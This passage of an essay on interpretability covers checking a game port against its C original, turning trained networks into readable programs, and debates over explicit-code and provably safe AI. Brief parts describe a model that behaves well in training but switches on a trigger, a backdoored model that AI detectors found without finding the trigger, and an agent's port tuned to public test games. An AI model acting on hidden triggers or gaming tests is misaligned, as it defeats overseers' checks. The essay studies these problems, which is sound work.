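More AI could help with the reading. A model that read the port file by file, as Mythos Preview did with OpenBSD, might well notice the strange condition about saddled ponies. But AddressSanitizer couldn't confirm the problem, because the code doesn't crash or misuse memory, so the model would need to know how a fight is supposed to work.

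### Comparing hidden state

Lockwood gave his agent that information by using the original game as the standard. The method works as follows:

1. Change the original C program so that after every keystroke it writes out facts that don't appear on the screen, such as each monster's position, hit points, tameness and fear.
2. Make the JavaScript port write out the same facts in the same form. Switching this recording off must leave the game's normal behaviour unchanged.
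3. Play the same keystrokes in both programs.
4. Compare the two records from the beginning and stop at the first fact that differs.
5. Report the keystroke, the random-number call, the creature, the fact in question, both values and the nearby place in the C code.
6. Have the agent repair the function responsible, and start again.

Stopping at the first difference matters because it is usually the closest to the cause, and one wrong number soon leads to others. If a monster has the wrong number of hit points, it may survive a fight it should have lost, and then its position will be wrong too.

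The comparison would fail for Xeophon at the keystroke that makes the zombie disappear, because the zombie should have 0 hit points and has 2. Changing the message or the picture wouldn't help. The agent could in principle write a special rule that set the zombie's hit points to 0 and the pony's maximum to 8, but it would need another rule for every creature in every recorded game, and at some point programming the actual fight would be less work. Lockwood also organized the agent's tasks around individual C functions, gave it the original source for each, and rejected any change that made earlier results worse.

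The same method can catch mistakes that stay hidden for a long time. In one of the secret games, Xeophon put a monster called a grid bug three squares from where it belonged. The grid bug stayed in the dark for sixty keystrokes, so every screen was correct. Lockwo had it on the right square throughout.

In mid-July, Xeophon led the contest's category for AI agents and Lockwo was fourth. Xeophon's score was nearly perfect on the public games and much lower on the secret ones. Lockwo scored far less overall but lost much less of its score on the secret games, as one would expect if its code follows the games' real rules. However, these are only two contestants, and they differed in more than the comparison of hidden state. Lockwood's other precautions may explain part of the result.

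The comparison covers only the facts Lockwood chose to record. If he had left tameness off the list, the port could have lost track of whether the pony was tame, and the two records would still have matched until the pony did something a tame animal wouldn't. Bau thinks that deciding which hidden facts must stay correct is now the programmer's main job on very large programs, because people can no longer review everything. He chose hit points as an example only after reading Xeophon's code and seeing what was missing, so programmers still need to read some of the code to know what to measure.

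The method also has the same limits as testing, because it checks only the games that someone has recorded. It needs an original program to compare with, so for a new program someone would have to write down what should be true after each step, which amounts to supplying the invariants. Even when there is an original, it may be wrong. When Joshua Bloch translated TimSort from C into Java, he copied the bug in its merging rule. Comparing the run stacks of the two versions after every merge would have revealed no error, because the rule would have made the same choices in both.

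## Turning learned models into readable programs

Lockwood's agent worked from a readable original, the C code of NetHack. Several research groups have tried the harder task of turning a trained neural network into a program that people can read. People could then read the program to understand the method found in training.

Such a program can fail in two ways. It may be unfaithful to the network, giving different answers on some inputs or reaching the same answers by different steps. Or it may be perfectly faithful and still make no sense to a reader. A network trained to add shows how different these two problems can be.

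### Addition by rotation

In modular addition, numbers wrap round after reaching a fixed size, like the hours on a clock or the integers in Java. With a modulus of 7, the sum of 5 and 4 is 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7. In Python this takes one line:

```python
return (a + b) % 7
```

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on sums like this. The networks had learned to turn numbers into angles and add them by rotating round a circle. Following the account in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), the method for a modulus of 7 looks like this:

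1. Turn `a` and `b` into angles, with each unit worth one seventh of a full turn, and find the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. Combine these with the school formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum. This gives the cosine and sine of the angle for `a + b`.
3. For each possible answer `c`, use a similar formula to find the cosine of the angle for `a + b − c`.
4. Repeat with each unit worth two sevenths of a turn. Add the cosines for each `c`, and choose the `c` with the largest total.

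For 5 and 4, the cosines are:

| Possible answer `c` | Unit of one seventh | Unit of two sevenths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The answer is again 2. A cosine reaches 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns, and here that requires `a + b − c` to be a multiple of 7. One size of unit would be enough in principle, but adding a second widens the gap between the right answer and the next-best answers from 0.38 to 1.60. Nanda and colleagues' networks used between three and eight sizes, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

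Written out in Python, the method becomes:

```python
best = 0; best_total = -10
for c in range(7):
    total = 0
    for k in (1, 2):
        w = 2 * pi * k / 7
        x = cos(w*a) * cos(w*b) - sin(w*a) * sin(w*b)
        y = sin(w*a) * cos(w*b) + cos(w*a) * sin(w*b)
        total = total + x * cos(w*c) + y * sin(w*c)
    if total > best_total:
        best = c; best_total = total
return best
```

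The two programs agree on all 49 pairs of numbers from 0 to 6. But someone reading the longer one without an explanation would have to recognize several trigonometric formulas to see that it adds. The longer program is also much tidier than the network, which has no cosine function and only approximates cosines with its weights.

The one-line program reproduces the network's answers but not its method. To check the network's method, Nanda and colleagues examined its weights and internal activity, and removed particular frequencies (the different sizes of unit) to see how the answers changed. That work doesn't automatically carry over to other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in a network that adds numbers shown as images, but other researchers have found that changing the training settings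 can produce a quite different mechanism.

### MIPS: from a network to Python

Nanda and colleagues did their analysis by hand. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process for simpler networks with a system called MIPS. MIPS works with *recurrent* networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers, the *hidden state*, as a memory of what came before.

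MIPS first looks for the smallest network that does the task without a mistake on 65,536 test examples. Its weights usually look random because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. MIPS therefore converts the network's weights to a simpler set and rounds any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.

Next, MIPS records the network's hidden state on many examples and looks for a pattern. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of two binary digits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. If the states stand for whole numbers, they fall on evenly spaced points. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are each 0.2 more than a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS reads them as 1, 2, 4 and 5.

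The network has now become a *finite-state machine*, a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and input. It resembles the table for the five-state Turing machine, but without the tape. The last step is *symbolic regression*, a search for short formulas that reproduce the table. MIPS puts the formulas into a standard Python loop. For binary addition, the heart of the result is:

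```python
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here `c` and `d` are the next digits of the two numbers, `a` is the digit of the answer, and `b` is the carry. The operator `^` gives 1 when an odd number of these digits are 1. This is ordinary column addition, which MIPS recovered without seeing any human code.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. The networks could do all 62, because Michaud and colleagues had dropped any task that their networks couldn't learn. So MIPS failed to translate almost half of the working networks. In some, noise put a few wrong entries in the table, which made the search for an exact formula fail. Others, such as those that found the most common number in a list, stored continuous quantities instead of separate states.

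A task counted as solved only if its program got every test answer right. Michaud and colleagues proved only the binary adder correct, after translating it into Dafny. They write that the proof covers "any" binary numbers, but its precondition requires exactly ten digits. That leaves 1,048,576 possible pairs, few enough for a computer to test them all. The program also drops the final carry, so 1,023 plus 1 comes out as 0. The proof still holds because Dafny's ten-digit binary numbers also wrap round to 0 after 1,023.

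### Correct code that explains little

Another of the extracted programs adds up the last five numbers in a list. It starts with

`a = 198; b = -11; c = -3; d = 483; e = 0`

and, for each new number `x`, calculates

```python
next_a = -b + c + 190
next_b = b - c - d - e + x + 480
next_c = b - e + 8
next_d = -b + e - x + 472
next_e = a + b - e - 187
```

The output is 483 minus the new `d`. A programmer would simply store the last five numbers and add them.

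The program is nevertheless right for every list. If all the inputs are 0, the five variables keep their starting values. Replacing one of the zeros with a 1 changes the variables as follows:

| Steps, counting from the 1 | `a` | `b` | `c` | `d` | `e` | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | +2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
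| 5 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 1 counts towards exactly five outputs and then has no further effect. Since the program only adds and subtracts, the effects of different inputs add up, which proves the program correct. Nothing in the code suggests this argument, though. The paper prints the program twice, with different starting values for four of the five variables, and both versions are correct because the difference disappears after one step.

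MIPS's simplifying stage can turn this program into the obvious one that stores five numbers, so some of the obscurity is avoidable. But the paper's list of finished programs still includes the obscure version, and another program uses a condition of six long clauses just to check whether two digits are both 1. In *Position Paper*, Juliano (2019) had proposed that machine learning systems should produce source code. He expected the first results to be unreadable and warned that "incomprehensible source code is just another type of opaque model".

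### Transformers that become programs

Transformers are now more widely used than recurrent networks. In a transformer, components called *attention heads* determine, for each position in the input, which other positions to take information from. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts every head to reading named variables and following a rule that a person could write as a series of `if` statements. Training begins with a mixture of possible rules for each head and gradually settles on one. Because of these restrictions, the finished model can be converted directly into a Python program that behaves identically.

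The restrictions reduce accuracy. On five of seven small tasks, such as reversing or sorting a list of up to eight items, the programs were more than 99 percent accurate, but on one they were only 76 percent accurate. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. But the programs were better than a standard transformer of similar size at finding names of people and places in news text.

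One of the programs sorts lists of up to eight items. It is about 300 lines long, not counting a table of learned weights, and consists of rules of thumb. One attention head checks for a 1 when the program fills an early position and for a 4 when it fills a later one. If there is a 4, the program becomes more likely to put a 4 in positions three to six. Together, these rules give the right order more than 99 percent of the time. Fung's puzzling sort takes four lines and works on every list. Friedman and colleagues note that people can examine the programs with ordinary debugging tools, but concede that the results can be "complicated and non-intuitive".

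Two projects from 2026 continue this work. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents a transformer whose attention heads only copy numbers from one position to another, while separate tiny networks do the arithmetic. Symbolic regression then finds a formula for each of these networks. The resulting programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks. They also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS can't handle.

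For the task of checking whether exactly one of the last two binary digits is 1, the extracted code multiplies and adds constants such as −0.41, 3.57 and −0.56. Algebra software reduces it to

*x* + *y* − 2*xy*,

which is 1 when the digits differ and 0 when they match. With the constants as printed, the original code gives about 0.006 for two zeros, 0.995 when the digits differ and −0.014 for two ones. The tidy formula is the same only after rounding. That is harmless here, but each such step makes the program easier to read by moving it slightly away from the network.

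In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start from small transformers with a standard design. They prove that every such transformer has an exactly equivalent program, under a simplifying assumption. But that program grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they cut out the parts that make little difference. They call the result faithful if it matches the network's response on at least 90 percent of inputs. Java's old binary search would easily pass such a test against a correct version, because the two differ only on lists of more than a billion items.

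The method often found short programs for tasks such as copying text or counting brackets in networks that could handle longer inputs than those they were trained on, but it failed on networks that couldn't. Huang and colleagues suggest that those networks work in a more tangled way that no short program describes. If so, the method works best on the networks that already behave most predictably.

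It may be possible to translate parts of larger models into programs. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes programs that imitate individual attention heads in language models. When the researchers replaced heads with these programs, the model's behaviour often didn't change much. This directly tests whether the programs are faithful to the heads, at least on the text the researchers tried.

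### Driving and scheduling by program

Another approach is to search for a program that acts like the network, without looking inside the network. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) did this in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions. They trained a network to drive in a car-racing simulator, then searched a small programming language for the program whose decisions came closest to the network's.

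The programs drove acceptably but not as well as the networks, according to the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their readability came partly from the user, who had to supply a program template before the search began, as *Human-Readable Programs as Actors of Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Critic-Moderated Evolution* (2024) points out. Researchers had also reported that such programs handled unfamiliar situations better than networks did. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) re-examined several of these experiments, including the car racing, and traced part of the advantage to differences between the programs and networks that the experimenters hadn't controlled for.

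A more recent program, in *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), decides which job to do next. One of its rules gives priority to the job with the most work remaining if

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0.

AO measures how many operations are available, and ST measures how much their durations vary. The rule therefore favours long jobs when many operations are available and they take similar times. Anyone can work out the sum, so the rule is simulatable in Lipton's sense, but explaining why LD should have a weight of 0.79 is much harder. The researchers left experiments with human readers for later. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) used automatic measures of simulatability instead, and found that no single kind of program offered the best balance of readability and performance on every task.

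### Networks with most of the weights removed

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make networks easier to read by removing most of their weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then removed as much of each model as they could to find its *circuits*, the few parts it needs for a particular task. The circuits were about a sixteenth of the size of those in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well.

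One circuit predicts whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects each opening bracket, averages this signal over all the text so far, and predicts two if the average is high enough. This can fail because the average also depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 100 give only 0.02, so a long nested list can have a lower average than a short, flat one.

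Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict that the full model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake. The correct prediction is stronger evidence of understanding than a diagram that looks clear, because it led the researchers to an error they hadn't already seen.

Gao and colleagues chose tasks that looked simple, and each circuit they examined closely took about a day of a researcher's time. Their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers don't expect them ever to match the most advanced systems.

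A readable circuit can also misrepresent how the full model works. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a researcher in Anthropic's fellows programme repeated the work on simple English sentences. One task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the first name. Every sentence used to find the circuit had one male name and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many did this, and they failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81 percent of those sentences right.

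The same procedure even found a circuit of about 30 parts for the nonsense task of ending a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Removing parts of a network can evidently create behaviour the network never had. The researcher blames the method of finding circuits, not the sparse training. Gao and colleagues used a somewhat different method of removing parts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights instead of relying only on circuits, and finds that far more of them can be explained than in ordinary models.

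The problem also occurs outside sparse networks. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a popular tool for explaining language models, using a toy network whose workings the researchers knew. The tool could present a multi-step calculation as a sum of single steps that gave the same results.

### When there is a program to recover

By November 2026, AI models could do some of this translation themselves. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) studied a network that plays a small version of Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. They gave the network's weights and the rules of the game to two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Neither could run the network, but within about six minutes each had written a Python program that made the same move as the network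 in all 49,189 positions tested. Both programs predict where the ball will land and move the paddle there, and they show that the network's moves do not depend on the bricks.

However, this network had never been trained. Astra had written its weights directly, apparently by planning a strategy and encoding it, so the translators were recovering a program that was already there. Astra had left about 96 percent of the weights at zero, while a network trained for the same game in the usual way has hardly any zero weights.

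Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three new games of their own. Astra could tell from the weights where things were on the board, but it mostly missed how the games worked, such as which action did what. In another test, it had to identify a small language model that the researchers had deliberately corrupted during training. It picked the right model in all ten attempts, but never found the trigger for the bad behaviour or described the behaviour itself.

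## The dispute over AI written as explicit code

AI models can recover a readable program from a network's weights when someone has put one there, but they mostly fail with ordinarily trained networks. Johannes C. Mayer proposes on LessWrong that people write the AI as a program from the start, which would make this translation unnecessary. How much safer that would be depends partly on how well people understand programs they can read, and binary search and TimSort provide unusually good evidence on that.

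### The case for explicit code

Mayer argues that if a brain or a neural network can build an accurate picture of the world, it does so by some series of steps, and a programmer who knew the steps could write them in Python. Mayer expects the resulting program to be much longer than QuickSort but readable in the same way. Mayer also thinks that understanding matters more for safety than for ability. Companies keep making networks more capable without knowing what algorithms the networks have learned, but finding out why an AI has the wrong goals, and what to change, requires knowing which part of it is responsible.

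Another LessWrong user imagined a chatbot that a huge team of programmers had written by hand. It would play chess with an ordinary chess engine and use a syllable counter to help write poems. It would also have a long list of facts, including that penguins live in Antarctica. If a programmer changed Antarctica to Canada, its poems about Canada would start to include penguins. Researchers have made similar edits to trained networks, but they have to work out which weights to change. Juliano thought that AI in the form of source code could be a "best-case scenario" for safety.

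Daniel Filan made a related proposal in a June 2018 blog post, which his research centre announced in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2018). Filan expects powerful AI to consist of neural networks, and he wants tools that turn a trained network into pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. Developers could break each step into smaller ones until each piece was simple enough to understand within an hour using pen and paper. Putting the pieces back together should give the original network or something very close to it. If the two differ at all, Filan would release the reconstructed version as a precaution.

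In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, Filan explains why he doesn't want to rely on tests. Developers need to know before release whether a system might try to cause a catastrophe, but they can't simulate everything it will meet. He gives the example of a system that behaves well throughout training but changes its behaviour when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. No test could include those factors, because nobody has managed to find them. Similarly, testers couldn't trigger the overflow in binary search on a 32-bit machine, which couldn't hold a long enough list of `int` values, but someone reading the code could have found it.

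Mayer concedes that writing an AI by hand may take so long that someone else builds a dangerous one first, and that anyone who understood the finished program could take and misuse it. A commenter added that an AI made of readable code could probably also modify itself more easily.

### How well people understand QuickSort

QuickSort picks one item from a list, called the pivot, puts the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, then sorts each part the same way. A commenter who had interviewed many software developers guessed that fewer than 5 percent of them really understand it, including how some lists slow it down.

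The simplest version of quicksort, which always takes the first item as the pivot, is slowest when the list is already in order, though this isn't obvious from the code. Nothing is smaller than the pivot, so each round leaves all the other items still to be sorted. A sorted list of 1,000 different items takes 999 + 998 + … + 1 = 499,500 comparisons, while a list in random order takes about 11,000 on average.

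Mayer replied that those developers had probably never tried to understand QuickSort. Some properties are easy to see, such as that the result has the same length and items as the original list. Mayer didn't know offhand why the awkward lists arise, but was fairly confident of working it out from the algorithm alone within an hour.

### The two claims tested on real bugs

Mayer's first claim, that the basic properties are easy to see, holds up fairly well. In Java, both bugs crashed the program and never made it return a wrong answer. Readers who thought that any answer from these programs would be right were therefore correct, though they were wrong to think that the programs would always give one. They had missed the limits on how large a sum could become and how many runs could be waiting.

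But experts wrote both programs. Most of the professionals in Jon Bentley's classes found bugs in their own binary searches, and many wrong versions fail on lists of one or two items. Stanley Fung's four-line sort is another difficulty for Mayer. It only swaps items, so anyone can see that it keeps them all, but most readers would probably guess that it sorts in the wrong direction. A reader can confirm that no items are lost by checking each instruction separately, whereas the order depends on how the instructions work together over many passes.

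The second claim, that a reader can derive everything else, is true in principle, and Bentley set the overflow question as an exercise. But somebody has to think of the question, and the derivation can go wrong. Tim Peters mistakenly argued that TimSort's invariant always holds. De Gouw and colleagues discovered the mistake with a proof tool, then published a mistaken argument of their own for the number 49. The function at fault, `mergeCollapse`, is short enough to pass Filan's pen-and-paper test. People understood what it does in a single call, but the false claim about the invariant concerned the whole stack after many calls. An hour may be enough to derive QuickSort's worst case, but that seems optimistic for anything subtler.

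Explicit code was much more useful once people knew where to look:

| | Binary search in Java | TimSort in Java |
|---|---|---|
| What readers got right | Any position it returns holds the key | Any list it returns is in order |
| What they got wrong | The midpoint is always between `low` and `high` | Every waiting run satisfies the invariant |
| Where the mistake was | One addition | One missing check |
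| What repaired it | A different formula for the midpoint | One more condition in the loop |
| Can people prove the repair correct? | Yes, including for 32-bit integers | Yes, the stack never runs out of places |

In each case people could trace the failure to a few lines of code, and they can prove the repair correct for every possible list. Nobody can do anything comparable for the behaviour of a large neural network. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes formal verification among promising approaches, but concludes that current methods can't provide strong assurances about the most advanced systems.

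The bugs also differ in what a reader would have needed to examine to find them. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* divides transparency into three kinds: knowing the algorithm, knowing how the code implements it, and knowing how that code runs on particular hardware and data. Someone who knew only the binary search algorithm could never have found the overflow, which occurs only with 32-bit addition and a list of more than a billion items. TimSort's bug was in the algorithm, so Peters's written description was enough to find it. To count as readable, an AI would have to be transparent in all three ways.

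### The cost of understanding everything

A critic of Filan's proposal, replying to *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, pointed out that people rarely understand every part of a machine, even one designed by people. Despite long training in computer science, the critic didn't understand a laptop at that level, even though engineers built laptops to be understandable and teachers have written good explanations of them. The critic also noted that programmers often write bugs even in code that they wrote entirely by themselves and presumably understand.

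Filan answered that only a system's developers need to understand it, and that this seemed possible for laptops. The critic would have been shocked if anyone could trace a laptop loading a web page down to the individual circuits. The critic also thought that even if networks divided neatly into modules, a fully understood AI might cost 100 times as much as one that wasn't. Filan's best answer is that hardly anyone had tried, so nobody knew how hard it was.

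Making a program readable can also make it slower or less capable. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* warns that restricting AI to algorithms people can follow would leave it less powerful. A programmer who replied to Filan's original post could not find a bug in someone else's clever file compression code, and so rewrote all of it more plainly. The new version worked but was significantly slower. The same programmer expected pseudocode from a highly capable network to have so many interacting modules that no team could understand it.

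Python's move to Powersort is a more encouraging example. Peters replaced a merging rule that was hard to reason about with one that has a much simpler invariant, and most users lost no speed. But he could choose among several known rules that all worked, whereas nobody yet has even one explicit program that does what a large language model does.

### What a label guarantees

John Wentworth argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that explicit models look clearer than they are because people have labelled the parts. His example is a small diagram of causes. The season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's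 work. A program using the diagram would behave identically if someone replaced every label with random letters.

Wentworth thinks the main problem of interpretability is finding out what a model's parts correspond to in the world, and that labelling the parts doesn't solve it. A part called "tree" may not reliably respond to trees, whether it belongs to a diagram or a neural network. With a network, people at least know that the parts are unlabelled. In the comments, he extended the argument to large programs written by people, where variables often come to represent something other than what their names suggest.

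Both bugs fit this description. In the overflowing binary search, the variable `mid` held −647,483,648, which cannot be the midpoint of two array indices. TimSort's loop exited at a line with the comment "Invariant is established" when the invariant was false. These labels probably made the bugs harder to notice, because a reader who trusts them has less reason to check the code.

Still, the labels were useful in a way Wentworth leaves out. "The middle of the range" and "the invariant holds" are precise enough to test against the code, which is how de Gouw's team found the bug. This worked because both statements are about numbers inside the program. Reading the code can't establish that a variable called `harm` measures harm, because harm happens outside the program.

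Mayer thought Wentworth had drawn the wrong conclusion from true statements, because a network that adds by rotating angles is harder to understand than one line of Python that adds, however their parts are labeled. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who took part in both discussions, replied that this example is too easy, because nothing in the Python line needs a label. He suggested comparing a network of 100 million weights that recognizes images with a Python program of 5 million lines and a million meaningless variable names. The program, he said, would be only slightly clearer. At the speed of the code readers in Basili and Selby's experiment, one person would need about 19 years of full-time work to read it.

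Byrnes also found Wentworth's title too strong, since a model with five unlabelled numbers is easier to understand than one with 5,000 that works as well. But when the choice is between a trillion numbers and a quadrillion, neither model is understandable.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Some critics think language models are hard to understand because the world is complicated, not because the models are neural networks. A language model has to predict text about anything people have ever discussed. On this view, any system that did this equally well would have to contain an enormous amount of knowledge and would be about as hard to understand.

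This is only partly right. Addition modulo 7 is about as simple as a subject can be, yet trained networks still do it with cosines, so the method of learning evidently adds difficulties of its own. On the other hand, the comments on Wentworth's post mention large explicit models that people can maintain, such as the Unity game engine, Pixar's software for simulating light, and an epidemic simulator. There may be no one person who understands all of any one of these models, but their developers presumably can together. However, people wrote these models, and each covers a limited subject.

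Byrnes put the problem as a dilemma in a comment on Cole Wyeth's 2025 essay *Glass box learners want to be black box*. Either someone types a fact, such as that tyres are usually black, into the source code, or the program learns it. If people have to type in every such fact, the job is hopelessly long and the code ends up as complicated as the world. The Cyc project has spent decades entering common-sense knowledge by hand and has not produced general intelligence. If the program learns the facts, people can read the learning procedure but not necessarily what the program has learned. This is true of today's language models, whose training procedure is fairly short and well understood.

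Mayer accepts that the AI would have to learn, but wants to write a procedure that restricts the form of what it learns, much as programmers ban the `goto` instruction to keep programs easy to follow. For example, an AI might use only the concepts it needs for a given task, so that one designing an engine would have no reason to think about manipulating people. Byrnes doubts this, because people are part of the world and a program clever enough to work out engines by itself can work out psychology too. He also doubts that the form of stored knowledge has much to do with safety. The difference between advising someone and manipulating them matters a great deal, but it does not depend on whether a system stores facts as a diagram or as weights.

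The sorting bugs partly support Byrnes's second point. Neither program used `goto`, and both were neatly written in a well-designed language. Good structure helped people fix the bugs but didn't prevent them.

Wyeth's argument is more theoretical. He thinks someone could write a fairly short program for intelligence, but that it would grow complicated as it learned. He relies partly on a result by Shane Legg, which uses the same trick as Turing's contrary program. Given any program that predicts the next digit, 0 or 1, of a sequence from the earlier ones, a second program can run the predictor and always output the opposite digit. The predictor is wrong every time, yet the second program is only slightly longer, because it only adds an instruction to reverse the answer. So every predictor fails on some sequence that is barely more complex than itself, and a program that can learn every sequence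 up to a certain complexity must be about that complex too.

Legg's result applies to learning *every* such sequence, and the real world is presumably easier to predict than one designed to contradict the predictor. The result also shows only that a very general predictor has to be long, and something long can still be easy to understand, as a telephone directory is.

Wyeth's remarks on safety don't depend on the theorem. A simple program isn't necessarily safe, and a complicated one with the same aim may be just as safe. Simplicity also doesn't always make the aim clear. A language model is trained to reduce its errors in predicting text. That goal is easy to state, but it doesn't determine what the trained model will try to do.

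### A readable model without an agent

In *Research Agenda* (September 2025), Thane Ruthenis proposes a way round the dilemma, which is to have a machine write the readable program. The program would be a *world-model*, an explicit description of how the world works, rather than an agent that acts on its own. People could use it to solve problems such as how to make AI safe. He thinks reading it would be hard but possible, like understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

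His reasoning goes like this:

1. People understand complicated things by dividing them into parts. They can think about an economy in terms of firms and about a body in terms of organs, without following every worker or cell. This works because the world really does have such a structure.
2. The shortest complete description of a large body of data would use that structure, since it would state each general fact once instead of repeating it for every case.
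3. A computer should therefore search for the shortest description, with length measured in a language people can read, such as Python. A neural network would be a poor candidate, because every weight would add to the length.

Ruthenis expects two objections. The first is that any good world-model must be a mess, and he replies that people can largely understand their own world-models. The second is that AI systems based on explicit symbols have repeatedly failed. He thinks they failed because searching step by step through symbolic programs is a bad way to learn. His plan requires only that the final result be symbolic, so the search could use neural networks.

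The third step is the weak point. Wyeth notes that a description with all the repetition removed looks like random noise, and short programs are often hard to read. Fung's sort is one of the shortest sorting algorithms and one of the most puzzling. The table for the longest-running five-state Turing machine that halts has only ten entries, but it took decades to prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping. Ruthenis acknowledges that his program would probably contain some over-compressed code, but expects practical adjustments to deal with it.

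A researcher who works on generating programs from data commented that the plan seems to need a revolution in that field, and called the plan's goal "a distant point on a nearly blank map". Ruthenis answered that problems often look impossible with one set of tools and become manageable with another, as high-speed travel did when inventors stopped trying to breed faster horses. He considered the theory well developed for one of his three main subproblems, but he had no formal statement of another and had barely started on the third. He still hoped to finish in three to five years.

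Other commenters worried that the model would contain dangerous agents. People shape the world, so an accurate model has to represent them and other agents, and a detailed enough simulation of a dangerous agent could itself be dangerous. Ruthenis would leave agents out of the data where possible, for instance by modelling only biology. Commenters also worried that somebody could attach a powerful world-model to an agent, and he agreed that he shouldn't publish the key algorithms.

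### Proof instead of reading

Other researchers rely on proof. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that it is the only way to build AGI that people can be certain of controlling. They build on *proof-carrying code*, a program that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. The computer checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. Checking takes little computation and doesn't require trust in whoever found the proof, so even a hostile AI could supply one.

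In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, neural networks would discover useful knowledge and algorithms, and AI would turn these into ordinary code with proofs attached. People would generally use this code instead of neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify. Chips would run only code with a valid proof, and laboratory machines would make DNA only with a proof that it was safe. People would write the specifications, with help from AI.

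TimSort gives this plan some support, because a proof checker would have rejected the faulty step in the pen-and-paper argument for 49 places.

Tegmark and Omohundro say it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. The rule may be easy to write, but proving that a real computer obeys it requires assuming that the cryptography is sound and that the hardware and supporting software work as described. In 2026, AI models found weaknesses in widely used cryptography and helped to expose an overflow in software that verified Lean programs depend on. The rule about DNA is even harder to prove, because a proof that a molecule is safe for people would need a mathematical model of the human body.

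Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make that requirement explicit. Their proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable; and a verifier. A typical guarantee would have the form

*P*(the system violates *S*, according to *W*) ≤ ε,

where *S* is the specification, *W* is the world model and ε is a small number that society has agreed to accept. The AI itself could remain a neural network. People would need to read and understand *S* and *W* instead.

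Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade once engineers had a better theory.

Critics mostly attack the world model. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had earlier argued that a proof about a real AI might lose its relevance the next time physicists revised their theories. He suspected that such a proof was possible only for an imaginary AI with impossible amounts of computing power. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that itself uses formal methods, warns that guarantees are only as reliable as the model they are based on.

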